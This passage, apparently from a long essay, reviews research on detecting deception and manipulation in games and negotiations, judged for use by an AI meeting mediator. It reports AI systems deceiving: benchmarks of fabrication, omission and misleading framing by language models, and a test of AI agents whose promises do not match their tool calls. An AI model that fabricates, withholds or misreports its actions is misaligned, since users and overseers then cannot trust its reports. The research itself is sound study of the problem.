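*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), a newer classifier for Peskov's dataset, combined BERT with hand-picked language cues and facts about the game, such as the players' scores. It treated the labelled lies as reliable and all other messages as a mixture that might contain undetected lies. It reached a macro F1 of 0.60, which is the average of its F1 on lies and its F1 on honest messages. The F1 on honest messages is easy to raise when nearly all messages are honest, so a program that never flagged anything would have a macro F1 of about 0.49. CTRL-D would score about 0.67 by the same measure, but the two scores are not directly comparable because CTRL-D's test sample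 had a higher share of lies.

Kuwar and colleagues also found that language cues did not help a larger model that already had the game information. Its macro F1 was 0.547 without the cues and 0.545 with them. They argue that missing a lie usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. That may be right for a player about to lose a city, but a mediator that deletes messages should not put catching lies ahead of avoiding false alarms.

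### Which lies does it miss?

CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, the program found no explicit moves in the message, so it could not calculate the three numbers. This problem was bound to be common, because when Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted all 842 lies in the dataset by keyword, only 286 mentioned moves such as attacking, supporting or retreating. Others feigned friendship, gave a false excuse or withheld information, and more than half fitted none of the categories.

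An exchange in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), which also uses Diplomacy conversations, shows how a lie can avoid mentioning the speaker's own moves. France tells England that Germany had wanted France to attack. According to the AI-written commentary, France itself wanted the attack and was shifting the blame. The message contains no promise or request, and a detector would need the private conversation between France and Germany to check it.

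The other 20 missed lies did contain moves. When the researchers corrected the program's reading of these messages by hand, it detected five of the 20, and recall rose from 0.238 to 0.300. Better language processing would therefore help a little, but most of the missed lies had no moves to process.

The team also tried CTRL-D on Meta's much larger collection of 40,000 games involving people and Cicero. Nobody had labelled the lies in these games, so human reviewers compared flagged messages with the sender's final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and the reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its flags, compared with 28.2% of those from the second Llama method.

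Precision may have fallen because the games were different, or because the reviewers were measuring something different. They could see whether a player had kept a promise, but not whether the player had meant it, so they would count a change of mind as deception and miss a lie that involved no orders. They also looked only at flagged messages, so the test gives no estimate of recall.

### From messages to participants

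A mediator may care more about whom to trust than about which sentence was false. Hidden-role games directly test the ability to judge whom to trust. In Avalon, a minority of "evil" players know one another's identities, while most of the "good" majority know only their own. The players repeatedly choose a small team for a quest. Each team member secretly plays a pass or fail card, and a single fail card sabotages the quest. Everyone then discusses who might have sabotaged it. The first side to win three quests wins the game.

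Detecting lies and identifying evil players are different tasks. *Looking Into The Past* (2026), a paper on detecting deceptive messages in the game Avalon, notes that players on both sides may lie. In the usual version, a good player called Merlin must hide his identity or risk losing the game for his side. A detector could correctly flag one of Merlin's lies but wrongly classify him as evil.

Actions alone can identify a saboteur. If an honest player goes on a two-person quest and it fails, the other player must have sabotaged it.

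*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 250 simplified Avalon games with 5,000 statements. Each game has three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the investigator, must work out which two of the other four are evil. Language models wrote nearly all the dialogue, following instructions about each speaker's role, skill and tactic. The 37 tactics range from sharing evidence to misleading emphasis and outright lies.

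The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reason as the investigator, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. For each other player, the model had to consider how the evidence would look if that player were good or evil, assign a level of suspicion, and infer what the player believed. For strong suspects, it also had to infer what the player wanted the investigator to believe. The team kept back 25 games for testing and counted a game as solved only if the detector named both evil players and nobody else.

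| Detector | Synthetic games solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 |
| Guessing two of the four | About 4 (16.7%) |

A small trained model matched the best frontier model in the test, and all the models did far better than chance. The test had only 25 games, so a difference of two or three games between models is weak evidence that one is better.

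The detectors could use quest results, votes and team choices, and the discussion. Saad and colleagues argue that the discussion mattered most, because quest results alone were enough to identify the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games. But inconclusive results can still be useful, since a player who has been on two failed quests is a good suspect. The best detector's F1 rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.93 in the fifth, but quest results and talk both accumulated over those rounds, so the scores don't show which contributed more.

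Lies may also have been easier to spot in this dialogue than in real conversation. The researchers instructed low-skilled evil players to lie clumsily, with obvious tells such as contradicting themselves. They acknowledge that the text may lack the hesitations and changes of subject found in human deception.

### What happened with human players

Saad and colleagues also tested their detectors on 20 Avalon games played by people. Each game had six players and special roles such as Merlin. The investigator had to choose two of five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

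The best detector from the synthetic games solved 7 of the 20 games, or 35%. Average success rates across all the training methods ranged from 20% to 46.7%. The untrained model solved 40% with one prompt and 20% with another, so training did not reliably improve the final verdict. It did make the detectors better at identifying evil players round by round. Results also varied between repeats of the same method, with three runs of one training recipe solving 6, 8 and 10 games.

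The prompt made a bigger difference than the training. The results above come from a detailed prompt that explained how to weigh evidence and how many players to name. With a shorter prompt without this advice, the untrained model's best result fell from 8 games to 5, and models trained only on worked examples fell from an average of 8.5 games to 3.1. Many answers to the shorter prompt named the wrong number of players. The frontier models' results cover only the synthetic games, so how they would do with human players is unknown.

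Other work on hidden-role games has also produced encouraging results, but it is similarly hard to tell what they mean outside the game. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at sorting Avalon players into teams from about 55% to 78%. For comparison, calling everyone good would be 60% accurate in a five-player game with two evil players. The model learned to use accusations, votes and whether a player's claims fitted the outcomes. In early runs with another model, some reward schemes improved detection of evil players but reduced accuracy on good ones, a trade-off a mediator would also face.

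AI-written deception can be harder to detect than human deception. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify the hidden Mafia players in transcripts of the party game Mafia. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate when the players were language models than when they were people.

A detector may also be picking up the language of a role rather than lies. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf, in which hidden wolves try to pass as villagers. Language models played every part, and five other models could tell wolves' statements from villagers' with 61% to 70% accuracy, but nobody had checked whether the statements were true. When the researchers told models that they were wolves but asked them to speak with a villager's goals, the models' language still became more certain and more emotionally intense. Knowing a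 secret may change how a model writes even when it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

### Most talk contains nothing to check

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, tried to verify individual statements from people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a game in which players take secret actions during a "night" phase and then argue about who the werewolves are. The researchers used video to work out what each player had done at night and therefore knew.

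The MIDA benchmark contains 2,360 statements, each labelled true if it follows from what the speaker knew, false if it contradicts what the speaker knew, and neutral otherwise. An honest mistake can therefore count as true. For example, if another player swaps a villager's card during the night without her knowing, her claim to be a villager is wrong but is labelled true because she believes it. An AI model assigned the labels, and people who checked a fifth of the statements from one set of games agreed with 96.6% of the labels they checked.

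In that set, whose players were novices, 84.5% of statements were neutral, meaning questions, guesses, opinions and other remarks that the speaker's knowledge could neither confirm nor contradict. Lies were concentrated in a few kinds of statement. Among the more experienced players in the second set, 51.6% of claims about the speaker's own identity were false, compared with 18.9% among the novices.

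The table shows how some of the twelve models did. The second column covers only statements that were either true or false.

| Model | All statements correct, novices | True or false statements correct, novices | F1 on lies, novices | F1 on lies, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 27.6% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.3% | 39.4% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 26.0% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
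| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 4.7% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 68.5% | 0.00 | 0.16 |

None of the twelve models beat the 84.5% that a program would score on the novice games by labelling every statement neutral. Most chose that label very often, which is why they did so badly on the statements that could be true or false. Llama 3 8B did better on those statements in the novice games only because most of them were true and it often labelled them true. Its F1 of zero means that it did not correctly identify a single lie in those games.

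Kang and colleagues ran these tests between August 2025 and January 2026, mostly on models that were small or already old, so the scores are probably a poor guide to current systems. The finding about neutral statements doesn't depend on the model, because most of the conversation contains nothing that even a better detector could verify.

GPT-4o mini's accuracy on true and false statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4% when the researchers removed the earlier conversation. A mediator could easily keep a running record of what each player had claimed, done and seen, but giving the model such a record raised its accuracy only slightly, from 39.4% to 41.7%.

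### What an ordinary meeting lacks

Checking words against actions seems to improve detection, at least when a message proposes a specific move and the detector can estimate what each side stands to gain. In the museum's budget meeting, both conditions would often fail.

CTRL-D took its payoffs from an agent that had learned to play Diplomacy well. A mediator has no such agent for the museum. It could ask the four department heads how much they value each item, but a head who would invent a quote for lighting could also misreport her priorities, and the mediator would then be using one false statement to check another.

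AVCORP also assigns each player a side, with exactly two evil players in every game, so the detectors were never tested on whether anyone was deceiving the group. In most budget meetings nobody might be, and a detector that had learned to always name two people would wrongly flag two honest colleagues. Even when someone does lie, a role label may be too crude, because the head of exhibitions could lie about the lighting and be honest about everything else.

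Outcomes in games arrive quickly and are easy to interpret. An Avalon quest passes or fails before the next discussion, and a Diplomacy player either moved an army to Galicia or did not. The museum, however, might not receive the lighting invoice until months after dividing the money. If the bill came to $40,000, the head of exhibitions could say, perhaps truthfully, that the supplier had lowered the price. Kang and colleagues warn that their labels, which come from the rules of a closed game, do not transfer to real-life deception, where objective labels are rare. They advise against using models trained on the data for purposes such as hiring or interrogation.

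The gap is narrower where software records what participants do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests AI agents by comparing their promises with their tool calls, the commands an agent issues to other programs. If an agent promises to send an email, the benchmark checks whether it made a call that would let it do so. The comparison requires no guesses about payoffs or hidden roles, and the record is available immediately. But the benchmark checks only for a suitable call, not its details, so an agent that promised to send the museum's budget to the finance office and then emailed it to the head of marketing could still pass.

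## Can sincere cooperation be told from performed cooperation?

Checking words against actions can expose someone who breaks a promise, but not someone who keeps it only while it suits her. Suppose the museum's head of marketing supports her colleagues' requests at three budget meetings because she wants their votes at the fourth, when she plans to take a large grant for her own department. Until then, her messages and votes may be identical to those of a colleague who just wants a fair split. This is performed cooperation, cooperative talk or conduct that people keep up for advantage and will abandon once defecting benefits them more.

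### Habermas on sincerity

Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, distinguished communicative action from strategic action in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding and let good reasons change their minds. In strategic action, they try to get a result by influencing one another. Strategic action can be open, as when the head of conservation announces that she will reject anything below $70,000. Performed cooperation is concealed strategic action, in which someone gives reasons and listens politely but only wants to get her way.

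Habermas thought that anyone who speaks seriously claims that her statement is true, that it is appropriate under shared norms, and that she means it. Listeners can dispute the first two claims by asking for evidence or reasons. Argument can't settle whether she means it, because any further assurance is another statement to doubt. She can show her sincerity only by acting as she said she would. If Habermas is right, a mediator that has only the conversation lacks the evidence to tell whether a speaker is sincere.

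### Cheap talk

Game theorists reach a similar conclusion by studying cheap talk, such as the promises in Diplomacy. Farrell and Rabin (1996) note that such messages "may affect the listener's beliefs". They aren't always worthless, since two colleagues who want to have lunch together have no reason to lie about which café they are going to. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree, but conveys less as their interests move apart.

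The prisoner's dilemma is a much harder case. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) uses a version in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one extra point whatever the other does. But each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever she plans to do herself, so an honest player and a cheat have the same reason to promise cooperation. In standard theory, the listener learns nothing from the promise, and both players defect.

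The same reasoning applies to any other signal that takes little effort to send. If a mediator started to trust participants who thanked their colleagues and acknowledged opposing views, participants who were only performing cooperation could do both.

### How much should a signal change the estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone is sincere after she sends a signal. This depends on the probability that she was sincere before the signal (the prior), and on the shares of sincere people and performers who send it. Suppose the prior is 60%, and 95% of sincere people promise to cooperate, but so do 90% of performers. A promise raises the probability only to (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.57 / 0.93, or about 61%. If the signal is instead an act that requires a sacrifice, which 95% of sincere people but only 30% of performers carry out, it raises the probability to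 0.57 / 0.69, or about 83%.

| Signal | Sincere people who send it | Performers who send it | Estimate if sent | Estimate if not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% |
| Costly act | 95% | 30% | 83% | 10% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that an act requires a sacrifice. They also show that failing to carry out such an act can be more informative than carrying it out.

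Performers have to lose more from the act than sincere people do. If every department head had to give up $1,000 to be believed, an honest head would lose as much as a liar, and a liar who stood to gain $20,000 would still pay. The head of exhibitions could send a better signal by letting the museum pay the lighting supplier directly and return anything left over to the shared pot. She would lose nothing if the quote really was $60,000, but if it was $40,000, she would lose the $20,000 she had hoped to keep.

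### Signals that are hard to fake

Conversation might also contain signals that people who are only performing cooperation can't easily copy. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people cooperate even when it isn't in their interest, and that these emotions show in ways that are hard to fake.

Bachi and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formal model. Before talking, each player chooses to cooperate, to defect or to be "nice". A nice player cooperates if she learns during the conversation that the other player is also nice, and otherwise defects. Each player learns the other's choice with probability p. If p is 1, two nice players always cooperate and get 3 points each. Neither would gain by defecting instead, because the other would notice and defect too, and both would get 1.

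For smaller values of p, and if the two players' chances of learning are independent, each nice player can expect:

3p² + 4p(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − p) + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p

Even a small chance p of reading the other player makes being nice worthwhile. But both players cooperate only when each has read the other, which happens with probability p², or 4% of the time if p is 0.2.

Under the model's assumptions, a player learns either the truth or nothing. A defector can therefore go unnoticed but can never pass for nice, though a skilled performer would try to. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, explain the evolutionary version of this objection. If cooperators had a reliable signal, any mutation that let defectors give it just as easily would spread. They add that an arms race between deceptive signallers and sceptical receivers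 could still produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

We therefore can't determine from theory alone how much a conversation reveals. If most people dislike lying or are bad at it, even unenforceable promises will be informative.

### Predicting who will steal on *Golden Balls*

The British television show *Golden Balls* is an unusually good test because the stakes were high and nobody told the contestants to lie. In the final, two contestants played for a jackpot that averaged more than £13,000. Each secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

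In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) analysed 430 contestants who chose whether to split or steal a prize. The contestants first talked for about 20 seconds and nearly always said they meant to split, but 46% stole. The 615 people who watched clips of these conversations predicted the contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time. Always guessing "split" would have been right about 54% of the time. Telling viewers the correct answer after each guess did not improve their accuracy.

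The researchers also trained an algorithm on 302 of the contestants, using facial expressions, voice, word choice and promises, as well as age, gender and the size of the prize. It was 65.6% accurate on the other 128 contestants, so the conversations and the contestants' backgrounds contained information that viewers had missed.

That is still far too inaccurate for filtering. If 46% of the test contestants stole, as in the full sample, the algorithm flagged about 68% of those who stole, but also about 36% of those who split. At the same error rates, in a group where only 5% of people planned to defect, about 9% of the people flagged would be planning to defect.

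Some of the algorithm's success also had little to do with detecting intentions. Age and the size of the prize were among its most useful inputs, and contestants above the median age were 30% less likely to steal. A mediator that used age in this way would treat younger participants as less trustworthy before they wrote anything. A text-only mediator would also have no faces or voices to analyse.

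### When should people see a flag?

In a second experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested whether the algorithm could help human viewers. 597 people watched the same 20 clips. Some saw flags on four clips, marking two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were correct, but the viewers didn't know how accurate the algorithm was. One group saw each flag before the clip and another saw it afterwards. A control group saw no flags.

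| Viewers' average results | No flags | Flag after clip | Flag before clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 36.3% | 26.7% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Correct guesses, "very unlikely" clips | 62.7% | 62.6% | 66.6% |

Flags had a much larger effect when viewers saw them before watching the clip. Both groups spent about the same time on each clip, so the early flags don't seem to have worked by letting people skip the evidence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that confirmation bias explains the difference, because viewers who have seen a flag look for evidence that supports it, while those who have already formed an opinion defend it.

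For people to act on a mediator's warnings, it should probably attach them before anyone reads the message. But an early warning is also likely to do more damage when it is wrong, because people would read an honest participant's message already looking for signs of bad faith. Across all the algorithm's extreme predictions for contestants it had not trained on, 64.3% of those for stealing were correct, compared with 79.3% of those for splitting, so warnings about defectors were the less reliable kind here.

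### Which promises do people keep?

Viewers might have done better by listening to the exact wording of a promise. *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (Turmunkh, 2017) describes an analysis of 564 *Golden Balls* contestants by Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder. They suspected that people who plan to steal prefer statements they can later defend as true. Someone who says "I will split" and then steals has plainly lied. Someone who says "I came here to split" can claim she changed her mind, and someone who says "I will split if you split" can say she didn't trust her opponent.

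| Type of statement | Example | Share who split |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and unconditional | "I will split" | 66% |
| Explicit and conditional | "I will split if you split" | 59% |
| Implicit and unconditional | "I came to split" | 58% |
| Implicit and conditional | "I think we should split" | 48% |
| None of these | "You seem like a nice person" | 32% |

Many contestants made more than one type of statement, so the first four groups overlap. After the researchers accounted for this and for differences such as age and gender, contestants who made an explicit, unconditional promise were 22 percentage points more likely to split, and those who made an implicit but unconditional statement were 12 points more likely. Conditional statements had no clear link to the final choice. Neither did asking for trust, as in "You can trust me", although only 32 contestants did so. Contestants who repeated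 a promise were not detectably more likely to split than those who made it once. *Malleable Lies* (2019), the published version of this work, also concludes that conditional or implicit statements are associated with less cooperation.

So cheap talk on *Golden Balls* was informative, contrary to the simplest theory. About 52% of all contestants split, compared with 66% of those who made an explicit promise, though that means about a third of those who promised still stole. Contestants who split were about 1.8 times as likely to have made such a promise as those who stole. In the invented example, the ratio was only about 1.06 for a promise and 3.2 for a costly act. Real promises were probably more informative than the invented one because many people find an outright lie unpleasant or fear for their reputation.

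An explicit promise might be less informative if the mediator has to ask for it. Turmunkh cites research by Belot and colleagues on a similar game show, in which contestants were more likely to keep promises they had volunteered than those the host had asked for. And if participants learned that the mediator trusted a certain phrase, those who were only performing cooperation and didn't mind lying would start to use it.

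As in Diplomacy, a broken promise doesn't prove a lie. A contestant might mean to split, then stop trusting her opponent and steal so that she isn't the only one left with nothing.

### Predictions after a longer conversation

In an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. The players predicted one another's decisions better than chance.

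*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and combines them with the original study and two earlier replications, for a total of about 1,370 predictions. Two of the three new studies found that players had some ability to predict cooperation, and the other found none. Across all six studies, the odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

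An odds ratio of 2.19 is a modest effect. If a player expected cooperation from 80% of the cooperators she met, she would also expect it from about 65% of the defectors. She would therefore suspect about 35% of the defectors and 20% of the cooperators.

Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, and told them only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. The students could not predict one another's choices better than chance. Neither could people who watched a video of the conversation knowing that they would have to guess. Viewers who did not know this in advance did best, but their guesses were significantly better than chance only for people of the opposite sex. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing the arms and leaning back, did not predict the students' choices.

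One explanation is that people can sometimes judge what someone plans to do in a game they have just discussed, but can't tell from small talk whether someone is generally untrustworthy. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments also differed in length and other details. If it is right, a mediator would do better to get participants to discuss the decision at hand than to judge their general manner. This would be possible in a budget meeting, where the decision is known in advance.

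### Talk can change intentions

All these experiments treat the final choice as something a good detector could have foreseen. But a conversation can change that choice, as when a participant who planned to defect decides to cooperate after talking.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Each person played seven games, and after every round there was an 80% chance that the game would continue. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they could chat with the model once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round.

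GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating, whether or not it could chat, so the difference came mainly from the people. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that about 40% of the participants who could not chat followed a strategy of always defecting. Among those who could chat once before each game, the estimate was about 2%. If talk only revealed people's existing plans, the two shares would have been similar. The chat and no-chat sessions took place at different universities, but differences between the students are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

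The most likely explanation is that chat helped people expect cooperation from the model and agree on a plan. A mediator that flagged a participant at the start of a discussion might therefore identify her current intention correctly but mispredict what she would do at the end. A false accusation could make her less willing to cooperate. In such cases the mediator might achieve more by helping participants agree on specific commitments than by guessing who would break them.

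However, more cooperation does not mean more sincerity. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated with people who cooperated and punished those who didn't, so even a purely selfish player could do well by cooperating.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that promises to cooperate were much more reliable than threats. Speakers who said they would cooperate if their partner did so followed through at least 94% of the time. Those who threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time when their partner defected. These figures combine statements by people and by GPT-5.2, but the model made almost all of them, so the contrast is mainly evidence about that model's behaviour, not about human honesty. In the games with chat before every round, people made threats in only 1.6% of their contributions.

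### Seeming fair for advantage

Performed cooperation doesn't have to end in open defection. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) studied how a negotiator could maximise its gains by lying about its priorities while still seeming fair. They found clear benefits from the "fixed-pie lie", in which the liar pretends to want the same things as the other side.

Suppose the heads of exhibitions and education have to divide some money and some weekend hours in the main gallery. As in Hale and Gratch's experiment, each has 100 points to split between the money and the hours.

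| Priorities | Gallery hours | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Education, real and stated | 70 | 30 |
| Exhibitions, real | 30 | 70 |
| Exhibitions, stated | 70 | 30 |

If both were honest, education could take all the hours and exhibitions all the money, and each would get 70 points. Instead, the head of exhibitions claims that gallery hours matter most to her too. She then offers education five-sevenths of the hours and keeps the remaining hours and all the money.

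Each side gets exactly 50 points by the stated priorities. She looks generous because she has given up most of what they both supposedly want. But she gets about 79 points by her real priorities, nine more than if she had been honest, while Education gets 50, which is 20 fewer.

An AI mediator that relied on stated priorities would see an even split and might itself recommend the deal. The head of exhibitions could be polite throughout and keep every promise she made. No quote or invoice could disprove what she says she wants. Over several negotiations, the mediator might notice that she kept giving up gallery hours for money, but this could also be because her priorities had changed.

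### What a good record reveals

If one conversation reveals so little, a mediator could keep a record of each participant's conduct over many. Suppose that sincere participants always cooperate, while those who are only performing cooperation defect in one round out of ten. If the mediator initially puts the probability that a participant is sincere at 60%, ten cooperative rounds in a row would raise it to about 81%, and twenty to about 93%. Repeated interaction can therefore expose careless or impatient performers.

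The record reveals much less about patient performers. If a performer always cooperates at ordinary stakes, a clean record is equally likely for both types, and the estimate stays at 60% however long it is. Anwar and Georgalos had the same difficulty inferring people's strategies. Someone who always cooperates, someone who copies her partner's last move and someone who would punish one defection forever all behave identically until somebody defects. In the games with chat between a person and GPT-5.2, only about 16% of rounds came after a defection and so could help distinguish these strategies.

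We can use the payoffs in that experiment to work out when a patient player who is only performing cooperation would defect. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 37. Defecting would gain a player 7 points at once, but if her partner then defected for the rest of the game, she would lose 13 points in each later round. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, she could expect four more rounds and a total loss of 52 points. Even a completely selfish player would do better to cooperate with such a partner.

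Suppose the stakes in a single round were k times as high. The immediate gain from defecting would be 7k, while the future loss would still be 52. The selfish player could cooperate in every earlier round and still defect once k exceeded about 7.4, or at any stakes in a round she knew to be the last.

Conduct at low stakes may also be a poor guide to conduct at high stakes because people see the two situations differently. In the earlier rounds of *Golden Balls*, contestants could lie about the value of their hidden balls. Van den Assem and colleagues, as summarised by Turmunkh, found that those who lied were neither significantly more nor less likely to split in the final. Many contestants may have regarded the earlier lies as part of the game.

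Habermas's view that people show sincerity through conduct therefore holds only for conduct that a performer would have avoided. A mediator should give little weight to cooperation that required no sacrifice, and more to occasions when a participant knew they could gain by defecting and still cooperated. If the head of marketing's three helpful meetings concerned requests of $2,000 each, they are very weak evidence of what she will do with a $200,000 grant.

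## Can competitive tactics and manipulation be detected when nothing said is false?

A participant can mislead or pressure a group without telling a lie or breaking a promise. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the head of education's message about school visits, which left out the two closed partner schools, or in the head of marketing's remark about the director noticing who holds up the budget.

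Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, divide deception by language models into three mechanisms. Fabrication is producing false content, and omission is leaving out relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion is making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. The head of education used distortion as well as omission. He wrote that visits fell "after" his budget was cut, which implied that the cut caused the fall.

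Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standardised tests) for deception by AI models. All 50 tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, though none made it the main subject. These benchmarks mostly measure whether models deceive, not whether they can detect deception by others, but designers of either kind of test have to specify what the speaker should have said to score omission and judge what a listener would infer to score distortion.

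Specifying what someone should have said is hard because every message leaves out nearly everything its author knows. A buyer who keeps quiet about her deadline is bargaining normally, but a department head who explains why visits fell should probably tell his colleagues about the closed schools. A mediator can't tell the two cases apart unless it knows what the group expects people to disclose.

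Pressure and flattery may not create any false belief. "You're the only one here who understands money" could be a sincere compliment and still win a vote from someone who wants to live up to it.

### Detecting what someone leaves out

*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise omission. Its benchmark, InfoCon, contains 29,480 short video clips from films and games of Werewolf. AI models labelled the clips using the whole film or game, along with the source text or the players' roles. Two people who relabelled 100 clips with the same evidence agreed with each other on 83%.

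The tested models saw only clips of 12 seconds or less. In one clip, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that will interest him. This is true, but she deliberately leaves out what the item is and why it matters. A viewer needs to know the plot to see that she is holding anything back.

The table shows how well the model Qwen3-Omni recognised five of the six labels before and after training on InfoCon.

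| What the speaker does | Recall before training | Recall after training | Precision after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses everything relevant | 13.0% | 90.6% | 48.4% |
| Withholds part of it | 46.9% | 16.3% | 60.5% |
| Fabricates | 12.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |
| Evades the question | 30.0% | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| Forcefully denies a challenge | 24.2% | 60.7% | 45.9% |

Training helped the model recognise evasion and denial, which leave traces in the conversation, but made it miss far more cases of withholding. The precision and recall figures imply that the trained model labelled about 57% of the clips as full disclosure, when the true share was 30%. It had learned to treat speakers as open unless something in the clip suggested otherwise, much as people do according to truth-default theory.

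A mediator would have the whole conversation rather than twelve seconds of it, but the decisive fact may be missing from that too, as with the closed schools. The simpler labels that many lie detectors use are also a problem. When Bian and colleagues reduced their six labels to two, they put withholding in the group "consistent" with truthful communication, because it contradicts no facts. They warn that a statement that withholds information can still mislead, but a detector trained only on the two groups would learn to treat it as truthful.

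### Labelling competitive tactics

Competitive tactics are easier to study because many of them are visible in the text. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,030 negotiations between pairs of people who played neighbours at a campsite. Each pair divided three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. The researchers randomly assigned each player a private ranking of the three goods. A package of the player's top-ranked good was worth five points, the second four and the third three, and players earned a small bonus for each point.

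Three annotators then labelled the tactics in 396 of the conversations, using nine labels for cooperative and self-interested behaviour. The table shows six of these labels. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The last column gives the F1 of the researchers' best overall model, which was based on BERT and took each message and the few before it as input.

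| Tactic | Example from the corpus | Agreement | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | "Hello, how are you today?" | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Proposing to work together | "Let's try to make a deal that benefits us both!" | 0.42 | Not tested |
| Citing one's own need | "I can't take cold and would badly need to have more firewood." | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Citing someone else's need | "we got kids on this trip, they need food too." | 0.89 | 0.79 |
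| Appealing to fairness | "That would leave me with no water." | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Playing down the partner's need | "Do you have help carrying all that extra firewood? Could be heavy?" | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The model did well on tactics with obvious wording and badly on the least common one, playing down a partner's need. Chawla and colleagues excluded from their analysis the two labels annotators agreed on least, empathy and proposing to work together. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) found a similar pattern in larger models, which were worse at identifying negotiation strategies than dialogue acts, the basic functions of a message. Current models would probably do better on both.

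But a correct label doesn't show whether a tactic is fair. The question about carrying firewood can't be false, and its wording is the same whatever the speaker's motive. If she has no use for more firewood, she may be worried about her neighbour's back. If firewood is at the top of her private ranking, she is probably trying to talk him out of it. If she also knows that he is anxious about an old injury, she is exploiting a weakness.

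One negotiation in the corpus shows that recognising a competitive tactic can depend on knowing a player's private ranking. A player told her partner that water was "a little important to us too", although it was her lowest priority and she had written in her private notes, "We don't drink water that often." Her statement was arguably true, since each package of water was worth three points to her, but it made giving up water look like a concession. She then let her partner have all the water in return for all the firewood, which was worth more to her. The annotators labelled her remark about water as cooperative.

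This resembles a mild form of the fixed-pie lie from the previous section, but it did little harm. The partner got all the water, which was his top priority, and one package of food. By the private rankings, she scored 22 points and he scored 19, and their total of 41 was one short of the maximum. Most people would call that ordinary bargaining. If he had given up something he badly needed to get the water, they might call it exploitation.

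A mediator may still have good reason to notice competitive tactics. Chawla and colleagues found that negotiators who appealed to fairness or cited other people's needs tended to score fewer points, and so did their partners. This is only a correlation, and a difficult partner might provoke both the tactic and the bad deal. But a mediator could treat a detected tactic as a cue to help the parties find a trade, without deciding whether anyone has behaved badly.

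### How researchers label manipulation

Research on manipulation usually starts with *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 4,000 film dialogues. Manipulation is rare in most conversation, so the researchers searched a large collection of scripts for likely examples, using 175 key phrases and a classifier trained to separate manipulative dialogues from merely offensive ones. Three students then read each selected dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation, which of 11 techniques the manipulator used, and which of five vulnerabilities the technique targeted.

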